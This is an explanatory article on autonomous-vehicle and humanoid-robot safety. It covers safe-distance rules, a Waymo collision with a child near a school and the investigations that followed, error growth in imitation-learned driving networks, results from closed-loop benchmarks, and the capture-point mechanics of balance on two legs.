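Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The four terms are then 14.5, 0.25, 113 and 53 metres, and subtracting the last from the sum of the others gives a gap of 75 metres. While the gap is longer than this, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely. Once it is shorter, the car must carry out what *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) calls a "proper response", a predefined evasive manoeuvre, within the response time. Similar formulas cover oncoming cars and sideways distances.

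Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules and a mathematical proof that following them prevents collisions. An engineer can check a car's gap against a formula far more easily than they can check the output of a large network. But to derive the safe distance, the engineer must know the response time and the limits on acceleration and braking, as *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes.

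The required gap depends heavily on those limits. Raising the rear car's assumed minimum braking from 4 to 7 m/s² cuts the gap from 75 metres to 27. At 65 mph, 75 metres is a gap of 2.6 seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it, forcing the car to drop back each time. The shorter gap avoids this, but it is safe only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. If worn tyres let it brake at only 5 m/s², and the other assumptions hold, it hits the car in front while moving about 30 mph faster than that car.

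The calculation also relies on perception. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the required gap comes out 7.5 metres too short. If it misses the front car, it can't check the gap at all. A check like this would have used the towed pickup's measured position and speed instead of a prediction. It might have kept the Waymo back if the software had correctly measured how far the pickup stuck out into the lane.

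It is harder to write a formula for people the car can't see. The full set of rules includes one about taking care where visibility is poor, but choosing a speed under that rule means deciding how likely it is that someone is behind a parked van and how fast they might run out.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, draws on video from the school and the car. The Waymo had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the street in front of that car and behind a Chevrolet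 Suburban. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Early reports described the Suburban differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the collision, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is arguably a stronger warning than a parked car, because children are likely to be getting out.

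Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not given an impact speed, but Waymo's numbers are at least plausible. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so the comparison implies that the software reacted 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive driver would have.

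Waymo did not name the model in its post, but the one it has used in testing represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. This is a demanding standard of attention, since real drivers are sometimes distracted. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) bases the model's response times on a statistical fit to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model responds faster when a situation turns more quickly into an obvious emergency, and engineers can adjust it to represent quicker or slower people. The tests cover only how a car responds once a conflict has begun, and Waymo combines them with other methods to judge whether its cars are safe.

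Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, objects to that starting point. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because a child appearing between cars is ordinary at school drop-off. He makes the same complaint about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a driver who sees someone park may expect the door to open. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

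*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes careful drivers, who notice risk in time, from competent drivers, who handle critical situations well. In these terms, Waymo's comparison is about competence, while Koopman's criticism is about care.

Waymo's own figures suggest that its car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17, assuming the same delay before braking, the same braking force and the same distance when she came into view. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph took a distance proportional to $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to $15^2 = 225$. At 15 mph, the car would also have covered less ground before its brakes took hold. A human driver going 11 mph would have stopped in time too, even after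 reacting 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo.

The limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car was well below the limit but still going too fast to stop in time. Its low speed is weak evidence of caution, because it had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. Driving at 11 mph instead of 17 would have added about seven seconds per 100 metres. That delay seems reasonable near a school at drop-off time, though a car that slowed this much for every line of stationary vehicles would take a very long time to cross a city.

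NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the time, the school and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this one did after the impact. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The agency sent Waymo more detailed questions about how the software recognises children and groups of children, how often the cars have passed through school zones, and what paths the software predicted for everyone involved. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

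The NTSB had not determined a cause in March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November without reporting any outcome.

### Avoiding obstacles on legs

A walking robot is slower than a car but needs more distance to stop from the same speed. It has to finish the step it is taking, and may need further steps to lose its forward motion without toppling. If a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second takes half a second per step and slows evenly over two steps, it travels 0.75 metres before stopping. A car braking from the same speed at 7 metres per second squared travels 0.16 metres.

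A car should avoid a kerb, but a legged robot may have to step over or onto it, so its software has to judge which surfaces can bear a foot. A suitable foothold is flat enough, not too slippery, and far enough from an edge. A 20-centimetre foot centred on a 28-centimetre-deep stair has four centimetres to spare in front and behind. The foot must also clear the edge of the stair on the way up. Some software chooses footholds explicitly and then plans the movement. The hiking humanoid of Zhu and colleagues does not choose footholds explicitly, but learned from penalties in training to keep its feet away from edges.

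Collisions are also harder to predict for a humanoid than for a car, because a humanoid's outline changes whenever a joint moves. A car's planner can check a path by sliding one fixed shape along it, but a humanoid's arms can hit a door frame that its body would clear, or hit the robot itself. If engineers represent the body as 30 parts, there are 435 pairs of parts. Many of these pairs can never touch, but the software has to check the rest, as well as the distance from each part to nearby objects. Keeping the arms still would simplify this, but a walking robot swings them partly to counter the twisting of its body, so restraining them also changes its balance.

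A walking robot's body or load can also block its cameras. For example, a robot might have a camera 1.2 metres above the floor and carry a box whose front edge is 0.4 metres ahead of the camera and 0.8 metres above the floor. The box hides the floor up to 1.2 metres ahead, where the robot's next two steps will land. The robot therefore has to remember ground it saw earlier, and its memory is only as accurate as its estimate of how far it has moved since. An error of 2% over 1.2 metres shifts the remembered position of a stair by 2.4 centimetres, more than half of the four-centimetre margin.

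Even without a box, the robot's knees and hands appear in its depth images. Software can use the measured joint angles to work out which points belong to the robot and delete them. If the software deletes too few points, the robot may try to avoid its own shin, and if it deletes too many, it may remove those belonging to a cat standing beside the robot's foot.

A walking robot's software cannot forbid all contact, as a car's planner mostly can, because the feet have to touch the ground and a hand on a rail may prevent a fall. The software must determine which part of the body may touch which object, and how hard.

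## Driving learned from recordings, and why its errors grow

A network can learn to plan a car's path by copying human drivers. Engineers record a car's camera footage and where the driver went next, then adjust the network until its output path matches the driver's. This method, called imitation learning, is the usual starting point for end-to-end driving systems. Engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation, and each recorded mile supplies hundreds of examples.

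Competent drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from a car that is drifting towards the kerb, and few examples of how to steer back. Suppose a network trained on these recordings steers slightly wrong and leaves the car pointing one degree off the direction of the road. At 40 mph the car moves 31 centimetres sideways every second. If it had 80 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane line in under three seconds. As the car drifts, its camera images look less like the training images, a covariate shift caused by its own steering, so the next steering output is more likely to be wrong too.

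### How fast the errors can grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on this damage that two of them had proved earlier. Divide a drive into $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the situations that the human reached. Then

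$$J(\text{network}) \le J(\text{human}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of the drive. The square appears because a mistake is possible at any of $T$ steps, and a mistake that the car never recovers from can spoil up to $T$ steps.

At ten decisions a second, a drive of 1,000 steps takes 100 seconds. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the extra cost is 1,000, which is already the maximum cost for 1,000 steps, so the bound is uninformative. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore caps the bound at the number of steps in the drive.

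The bound is much lower if the network also learns from corrections in situations it reaches itself. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over straight afterwards. When a mistake spoils only the step on which it happens, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 1. When recovery takes 20 steps, the bound is 20.

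Both results are upper bounds rather than forecasts. Even a car that never recovered from a mistake would stay below the first bound. With a 0.001 chance of going wrong at each step, it would spend an average of about 368 of its 1,000 steps off course. The two error rates also apply to different situations, and reaching 0.001 in the second may take far more training.

Ross and colleagues supply the corrections with a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a network on human driving, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. An expert then gives the right action for each one, and the engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. This works only if mistakes are reversible. A driver can correct a one-degree heading error but cannot undo a collision with a pedestrian. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*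 proves that in the worst case no method can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult an expert.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also match the human driver for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on when the driver is braking, so a network that receives images of the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't start braking.

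A recording of a driver waiting at a red light for 30 seconds contains 300 frames at ten frames a second, and in 299 of them the right action is to keep waiting. A network that has learned "if the car is stationary, stay stationary" matches the driver in 99.7% of these frames, but its car never moves off. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls this the inertia problem. It is a special case of what *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the copycat problem, in which a network repeats the driver's previous action.

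Testing a network on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal that it relies on a false cue, because the cue also predicts the driver's actions in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two networks of the same design, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted the human's actions better on held-back recordings, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

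One remedy is to train the network to predict the car's speed as well, so that it has to find evidence of movement in the images (*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). De Haan and colleagues instead trained a network to work with any of its inputs switched off, then used expert answers or trial drives to find out which inputs it should rely on.

### Turns that work only on recordings

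Researchers compare driving networks mostly on recordings, because such tests are cheap and repeatable. In NAVSIM, a widely used test, the network receives a recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. Software scores the path on whether it avoids collisions and stays on the road, and on progress and comfort. The test doesn't check how the network would handle the situation its path leads to.

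Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether leading networks can drive an ordinary turn at a junction. They used 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild real streets from recordings and render what the cameras would capture from wherever the car ends up. Four of the networks produced successful plans for 86 to 95% of turns on NAVSIM but passed only 9 to 68% in the simulators, even though the rule for passing there was more lenient.

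| Network | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

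(UniAD's NAVSIM score belongs to a separately trained version.)

In nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, and the most common failure was leaving the road. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage passed 87 to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road on Odyssey.

The team also measured the drift directly. When they placed garage at positions the human driver had reached inside a junction, 2 to 3% of its plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path within two seconds. The share rose to 12% when garage drove on from its own positions. The error rate on recordings was therefore at least four times too low for the situations the network reached by its own driving.

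Small heading errors could make the car fail a turn. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three networks fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, if the rotation was towards their weaker side. Gao and colleagues then took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. The car then passed 36 of them, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction.

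These pass rates don't show how often the networks would fail on a real road. Networks did best in the simulator their developers had used for training or for reported results, passing 64% of turns there and 36% elsewhere. Part of the failure may therefore come from unfamiliar cameras or steering controls. One of the team's own networks passed half as many turns when they swapped the controller on Odyssey. A manufacturer would face a similar mismatch when moving a network to a new car, though it could tune the network for that car.

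### What a score on recordings can predict

The oldest tests on recordings measure only the distance between the network's path and the human driver's. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven systems that other researchers had also tested in the driving simulator CARLA. UniAD had the smallest position error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score in the simulator, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest score with an error of 0.92 metres. Guan and colleagues point out that tests on recordings often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a parked van on a different but equally safe path.

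NAVSIM's score did much better, putting eight systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, a set of routes in CARLA, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But a test can rank systems correctly and still overstate how well they all drive. DriveSuprim had the highest NAVSIM score of the eight, 93.5, and completed only 60% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. SafeDrive had the best collision score on NAVSIM but came fifth in CARLA, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

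Recorded traffic also cannot react to the car under test. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one network and found that those with better collision scores on recordings tended to drive worse in closed loop. It suggests that this lack of reaction is the reason.

### What has improved in closed loop

Some of the clearest recent gains come from training networks on situations they reach themselves. Gao and colleagues started with the lane-keeping network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The network was not built for turns at junctions, and it passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and a second stage based on DAgger raised it to 76%. Together, the two stages also raised the pass rate from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the team did no training on either. Leaving out the correction examples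 lowered the final pass rates by 9 to 15 percentage points, so the corrections account for only part of the gain.

Training the network on deliberate pushes off course worked less well. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But its ordinary turns improved in none of the simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. It had learned to rely more on the navigation route, which on Odyssey can be metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the earlier version had driven cleanly, it managed 2 with that route and 11 with an accurate one.

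Other researchers have attacked different parts of the problem:

- *OPTED* (2026) reduces the cost of correction by using a teacher that needs no rendered camera images.
- *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) blames part of the gap on plans that a car cannot physically follow, and its method of refining them won a HUGSIM driving challenge.
- *TerraTransfer* (2026) dispenses with human recordings and learns from simulated self-play. It outscored published end-to-end systems on part of HUGSIM, but drove so cautiously that it often failed to finish the route.

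*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method for choosing among candidate plans. With it, the driving network Alpamayo 1.5 made more progress in the AlpaSim simulator and left the road less often, but collided slightly more. On NavSafe-∞, a closed-loop test of 280 dangerous events, the method raised another network's success rate only from 29.4% to 31.1%.

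Many improvements are still measured only on recordings. *DriveSafer* (2026) cut the number of plans with a NAVSIM score of zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, but this is little evidence of whether a car following those plans would stay on the road. One way to test that is in simulators that rebuild recorded streets, and some researchers now generate new scenes with neural networks. But according to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), most methods that improve closed-loop driving have been developed on public datasets and simulators, so it is unclear how well they transfer to a new vehicle.

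### Whether scale and general knowledge will cover rare cases

Many developers expect larger networks and more data to solve much of this. Training on more driving exposes a network to more rare cases, and a network also trained on text and pictures may recognize a flood or a falling ladder even if neither appeared in its driving data. There is some evidence that more driving data helps. Wang and colleagues report that a Waymo team found closed-loop failures fell steadily within one family of networks as data and computing power grew.

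The gain depends on how steep that relationship is. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to $N^{-0.3}$, where $N$ is the amount of data and the exponent is invented. Ten times as much data would then halve the failure rate, but cutting the rate a hundredfold would take almost five million times as much data.

The evidence for general knowledge is weaker, and much of it comes from recordings. Xu and colleagues released 4,021 clips of rare scenes and had experts rate three possible paths in each from 0 to 10. A network's score depends on how closely its path matches a well-rated one, with a minimum of 4. Poutine, the best vision-language model they compared, scored 7.99. Another, AutoVLA, scored 7.56, practically the same as a small network without a language model (7.54). Vision-language models can therefore do well on rare scenes, but using one doesn't guarantee good results. The test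 also didn't require any of them to continue driving after their own mistakes.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving models in closed loop on unfamiliar scenes. They built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, each with a familiar scene and the same scene with one thing changed, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. Orion, which also contains a language model, had the smallest relative drop, but it succeeded on only 52% of the familiar routes.

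Some of the failures seem to come from reliance on false cues. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so recognition errors can't explain its failures. Its score for avoiding roadworks fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. When they blocked the road with a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, the four best models all failed, including one whose lidar should have measured a solid surface. The models did better when they only had to brake for something unfamiliar, with a combined measure of driving quality and success falling by 7%.

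Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, found larger drops in scenes with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. LEAD's driving score fell from 94.7 on Bench2Drive to 40.0, and SimLingo's from 85.1 to 41.0. These scenes had no matching familiar versions for comparison, so some of the drop may be due only to their greater difficulty.

These results do not rule out that larger models and more data would help, because CARLA's graphics are crude, many of the models in *Fail2Drive* are a few years old, and Waymo and Tesla have far more data than a university laboratory. But scale may help with one kind of failure more than another. *Improving Robustness for ADS* (von Stein, 2025) traces failures both to rare scenes and to changes in the system's own state. More recordings of good drivers add rare scenes, but they add few examples of a car that has entered a junction four degrees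 off course. Knowing what a flood is does not help the car correct its course either. After closed-loop training, the small openpilot network passed more AlpaSim turns than the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, though the margin was within the statistical uncertainty.

Experience on real roads has not yet covered every rare case. Waymo's cars were still entering coned-off lanes in November 2026, despite the many miles they had driven.

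## The mechanics of balance on two legs

A humanoid robot that leans slightly too far often has less than a second to recover, compared with the few seconds a driving network has to correct a slight steering error before the car leaves its lane. The robot has less time because gravity makes the lean grow even if the software makes no further mistake. Engineers can estimate how fast the lean grows, and whether the robot can still recover, from its height, speed and foot size.

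### Why feet can push but not pull

A robot's centre of mass is the average position of all its parts, weighted by their mass. Its motors cannot move this point sideways unless something outside the robot pushes back. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* (Wieber, Tedrake and Kuindersma, 2016) shows this by counting the ways a robot can move. A robot with $N$ motorised joints has $N + 6$: one for each joint, three directions in which the whole body can shift, and three in which it can turn. No motor drives the last six, so the robot has to control them through its contact with the ground.

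The support area is the region inside a rubber band stretched around everything that touches the floor. The centre of pressure is the average position of the floor's upward push, weighted by how hard the floor pushes at each point. If the toes are 20 centimetres ahead of the heel, and the floor pushes up with 600 newtons under the toes and 200 newtons under the heel, the centre of pressure is 15 centimetres ahead of the heel.

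A floor can push a foot up but cannot hold it down, so none of these weights is ever negative and the average always lies inside the support area. A foot bolted to the floor would not have this limit. If a robot's software commands a centre of pressure beyond the toes, the foot rolls over its front edge instead. Schuller, Mesesan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion*, explain that a contact can also fail when the foot slides or twists on the spot.

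### The inverted pendulum

The simplest useful model of balance, which Kajita and Tani derived in 1991, replaces the robot with a single mass $m$ at a constant height $h$, on a leg that weighs nothing. Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the mass and $p$ the centre of pressure. Because the height stays constant, the vertical force on the mass must equal its weight, $mg$. The leg pushes along the line from $p$ to the mass, so the horizontal force is $(x-p)/h$ times the vertical one. Dividing it by $m$ gives

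$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h}$$

The further the mass is from the centre of pressure, the harder it accelerates away. This is the linear inverted pendulum. To find out whether the robot can stop, engineers combine the position and speed of the mass into one quantity, the capture point:

$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot{x}}{\omega}$$

Differentiating this and substituting the first equation gives

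$$\dot{\xi} = \omega(\xi - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \xi(t) - p = e^{\omega t}\,(\xi(0) - p)$$

if $p$ stays put. The capture point therefore moves away from the centre of pressure, faster and faster. Rearranging the definition also gives $\dot{x} = \omega(\xi - x)$, which means that the centre of mass always moves towards the capture point. If the robot steps exactly onto the capture point and keeps the pressure there, the capture point stops moving, and the body glides to rest above the foot. If it steps too short, the body passes over the foot and falls forwards. If it steps too far, the body stops early and falls back.

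In *Capture Point*, Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006) turned this into a rule. A robot whose capture point lies inside its support area can recover without stepping. Otherwise it must step so that its support area covers the capture point. If its leg cannot reach that far, the robot needs at least two steps to stop, and it may not be able to stop at all.

### When a push makes a step unavoidable

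A robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up has an $\omega$ of 3.3 per second, so the distance between its capture point and a fixed centre of pressure doubles every $\ln 2/\omega$, or 0.21 seconds. If the centre of mass is half as high, the distance doubles every 0.15 seconds.

Suppose a push suddenly gives the taller robot a forward speed of 0.5 metres per second. Its capture point jumps forward by 0.5/3.3 metres, or about 15 centimetres. If the robot's feet extend 18 centimetres in front of its ankles and the centre of pressure moves to the toes at once, the centre of pressure is 3 centimetres ahead of the capture point. This drives the capture point back, and the robot recovers without taking a step.

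But sensors, software and motors all take time to respond. If the pressure stays under the ankles for 0.1 seconds, the offset grows to 21 centimetres, three more than the toes can cover. Pressing on the toes then only slows the capture point's advance, so the robot has to step. To avoid stepping, it would have had to shift the pressure to its toes within about 0.05 seconds.

Feet usually extend less far behind the ankle than in front. If a robot's foot extends seven centimetres behind the ankle, a push that moves its body backward at more than 0.23 metres per second forces it to take a step, even if it reacts instantly.

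### Ankles, hips and arms

Foot length and the strength of the ankle motors both limit the recovery in which the robot presses on its toes. Holding a weight of $mg$ at a distance $d$ in front of the ankle takes a torque of $mgd$. A 79-kilogram robot standing on one foot with the pressure centred 18 centimetres ahead of the ankle needs 140 newton-metres. If the motor can deliver only 80, the centre of pressure can move no further than about 10 centimetres ahead, even on a longer foot.

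A robot can also bend quickly at the hips or whirl its arms, as people do on a narrow ledge. When the hip motors swing the torso forwards, the floor pushes back on the feet and slows the fall. Pratt and colleagues modelled this by replacing the point mass with a flywheel, a heavy wheel that a motor can spin up. A torque $\tau$ on the wheel adds a term to the pendulum equation:

$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - p) - \frac{\tau}{mh}$$

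The capture point then widens into a capture region, a range of foot positions from which the robot can stop. The simulated robot in the study weighed 25 kilograms, had a hip motor of 100 newton-metres and could pitch its torso by 135 degrees. By the study's formulas, its region extends about seven centimetres further in each direction. The robot withstood a push of 0.2 metres per second without stepping, although its feet were single points. With a more realistic torso swing of 45 degrees, the gain falls to three centimetres.

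Friction limits the hip torque too. The coefficient of friction is the largest sideways force a contact can take, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. With the body above the foot, full hip torque on this robot needs a coefficient of 0.44. Schuller and colleagues normally assume 0.4 for their own robot, and at that value the foot would slip before the motor reached full torque. The benefit is also brief, because the torso has to stop turning, and stopping it pushes the body the wrong way.

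### Stepping

A step moves the support area, but the capture point keeps moving while the leg swings. Suppose the pushed robot takes another 0.3 seconds to put its foot down after the 0.1-second delay. If the pressure stays under the ankle of the standing leg the whole time, the foot has to land 57 centimetres ahead. If the robot shifts the pressure to its toes during the swing, 26 centimetres is enough. A robot whose legs can reach 50 centimetres could therefore stop in one step only if it used its toes.

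More steps extend the limit, though not by much. Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, give the largest offset from which the pendulum can stop in $N$ steps:

$$d_N = e^{-\omega T}(\ell + d_{N-1}), \qquad d_0 = 0$$

Here $\ell$ is the longest possible step, $T$ is the time each step takes, and $d_N$ is the distance from the standing foot to the capture point when the step begins. The formula assumes that the pressure stays at one spot under each foot. With $\ell$ at 50 centimetres and $h$ at 0.9 metres, it gives these limits:

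| Steps allowed | 0.4 seconds per step | 0.3 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 cm | 19 cm |
| 2 | 17 cm | 25 cm |
| 3 | 18 cm | 28 cm |
| Any number | 18 cm | 30 cm |

Beyond the limit in the bottom row, the pendulum falls no matter how many steps it takes. Stepping a quarter faster raises that limit by more than 60%. This agrees with *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs* (2016), which concludes that stronger actuation and longer steps let a robot recover from larger disturbances.

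All of this assumes that the ground is clear where the foot needs to land. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues plan steps inside a chain of obstacle-free rectangles, and limit the robot's motion in each so that it can always stop before the edge. In simulation, a Digit robot planned its steps on the assumption that a door was open. When it found the door closed, it slowed down and walked on the spot. The guarantee that the robot can stop applies only to the pendulum model of it in the planning software, and the method works only if the locations of the obstacles are known.

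The robot's other leg can also be in the way. Schuller and colleagues found this when they simulated pushes from 24 directions on TORO, a 79-kilogram humanoid with feet 19 centimetres long and 9.5 wide. TORO was walking on the spot and had about 0.35 seconds left in its step when each push ended. Stepping helped less when the push called for a foot to land where the standing leg was. These are the strongest pushes it survived, averaged over all directions, with the equivalent change in speed:

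| Methods allowed | Push | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ankles only | 13.5 newton-seconds | 0.17 m/s |
| Ankles and stepping | 20.2 | 0.26 m/s |
| Ankles, hips and changes of body height | 20.3 | 0.26 m/s |
| All of them | 25.2 | 0.32 m/s |

The combination beats any single method, but the average limit is still well below the 0.5 metres per second of the worked example. The physical robot did somewhat better in individual trials. It kept its balance on uneven ground without stepping after a 33.4 newton-second push from the front, though it had both feet down.

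TORO's software adjusts the robot's next step before it bends the body, because the robot can keep taking steps but soon reaches the limit of how far its body can rotate. Schuller and colleagues cite research showing that people, too, often begin a step early in their recovery.

### Slippery floors, soft ground and bad estimates

In the pendulum model, the horizontal force on the foot is $(x-p)/h$ times the weight. The foot therefore holds only while

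$$|x - p| \le \mu h$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. At 0.4, the centre of pressure can be up to 36 centimetres from the point below the centre of mass. At 0.09, the limit is eight centimetres, and neither of the recovery steps above would hold: the short one needs a coefficient of 0.11 on landing and the long one 0.34. If the software overestimates the grip, the foot slides, the body slows less than the software calculated, and the capture point runs on past the foot. A longer step makes this worse, because it pushes more horizontally.

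A robot can increase its grip by accelerating its body upwards, but not by moving its arms or hips. The upward acceleration presses its feet down harder. At 3 metres per second squared, it adds about 30% to the available friction, but only until the robot has to slow its rise, when its feet press down less than usual.

Schuller and colleagues tested this by standing TORO on a roller board with a friction coefficient of 0.09 against the floor and jerking the board. The robot stayed up, and their analysis indicates that it would have fallen without the upward push. But they had measured the friction beforehand and given the value to the controller, so the test doesn't show what would happen on an unexpected wet patch.

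Soft ground causes a different error. When the robot presses on its toes, the ground under them sinks and the foot tilts, so the pressure cannot reach the edge of the foot as it would on a hard floor. If a carpet or lawn reduces the usable 18 centimetres to 12, the largest push the ankles can absorb falls from 0.59 to 0.40 metres per second. The foot also sinks as it takes the weight, which changes the height that is assumed constant in the model.

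If the floor is two centimetres lower than expected and the foot descends at 0.4 metres per second, the foot lands 0.05 seconds late. If the pressure stays under the standing ankle, the capture point is by then 67 centimetres ahead of that ankle instead of 57. The robot loses more time if its software is slow to detect the landing, because the software does not use the new foot to control the body until then. A floor that is higher than expected can be worse, because the foot hits it while still swinging forwards.

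The calculation also uses the body's speed, which the software can only estimate. An error of 0.1 metres per second shifts the computed capture point by three centimetres. If the software uses that estimate to choose a foothold 0.4 seconds before the foot lands, the error grows as the capture point moves, reaching 11 centimetres at landing. An error of one degree in the body's tilt can add 1.6 centimetres before any growth. Controllers recompute the foothold throughout the swing because errors in later estimates have less time to grow.

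A robot can keep its balance despite small errors in where it steps. Pratt and colleagues argued that an approximate capture point is good enough if the error is no larger than about a foot, since the ankles can make up the difference. *Omnidirectional Capture Steps* (2013) describes a controller that aims to recover in one step but often only partly succeeds, because of delays, imperfect motors, the limits of the legs and the crudeness of the model. It corrects the remaining error in the next step, and the robot keeps stepping until it is steady.

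### From the pendulum to the whole body

The pendulum has no arms, knees or swinging leg, stays at a fixed height, and loses no energy when a foot hits the ground. A real leg has mass, so swinging it forwards disturbs the rest of the body. Schuller and colleagues measured this on TORO, where the swing shifted the range of forces available for balance even before anyone pushed the robot. Most controllers based on the pendulum assumed flat ground because of its fixed height, according to *Capturability-based Pattern Generation for Walking with Variable Height* (2018), which extends the capture-point analysis to a pendulum whose height can change.

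For many years, engineers used the pendulum mainly to plan ahead. *Capture Steps* (2020) calls one such method, preview control, the most popular approach to walking on two legs. The engineer or a planner chooses the footsteps, which fix where the centre of pressure should be at each moment. An optimiser then finds a smooth path for the centre of mass that keeps the centre of pressure close to those positions. It has to plan several steps ahead, because the body must start moving over the right foot before the left one can leave the ground. Honda's ASIMO belongs to this tradition.

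To follow such a plan, the robot needs a torque for every joint. Whole-body controllers calculate these torques from the full equations of motion, which Wieber and colleagues write in roughly this form:

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + n(q, \dot{q}) = \begin{pmatrix} u \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \sum_i C_i^{\top} f_i$$

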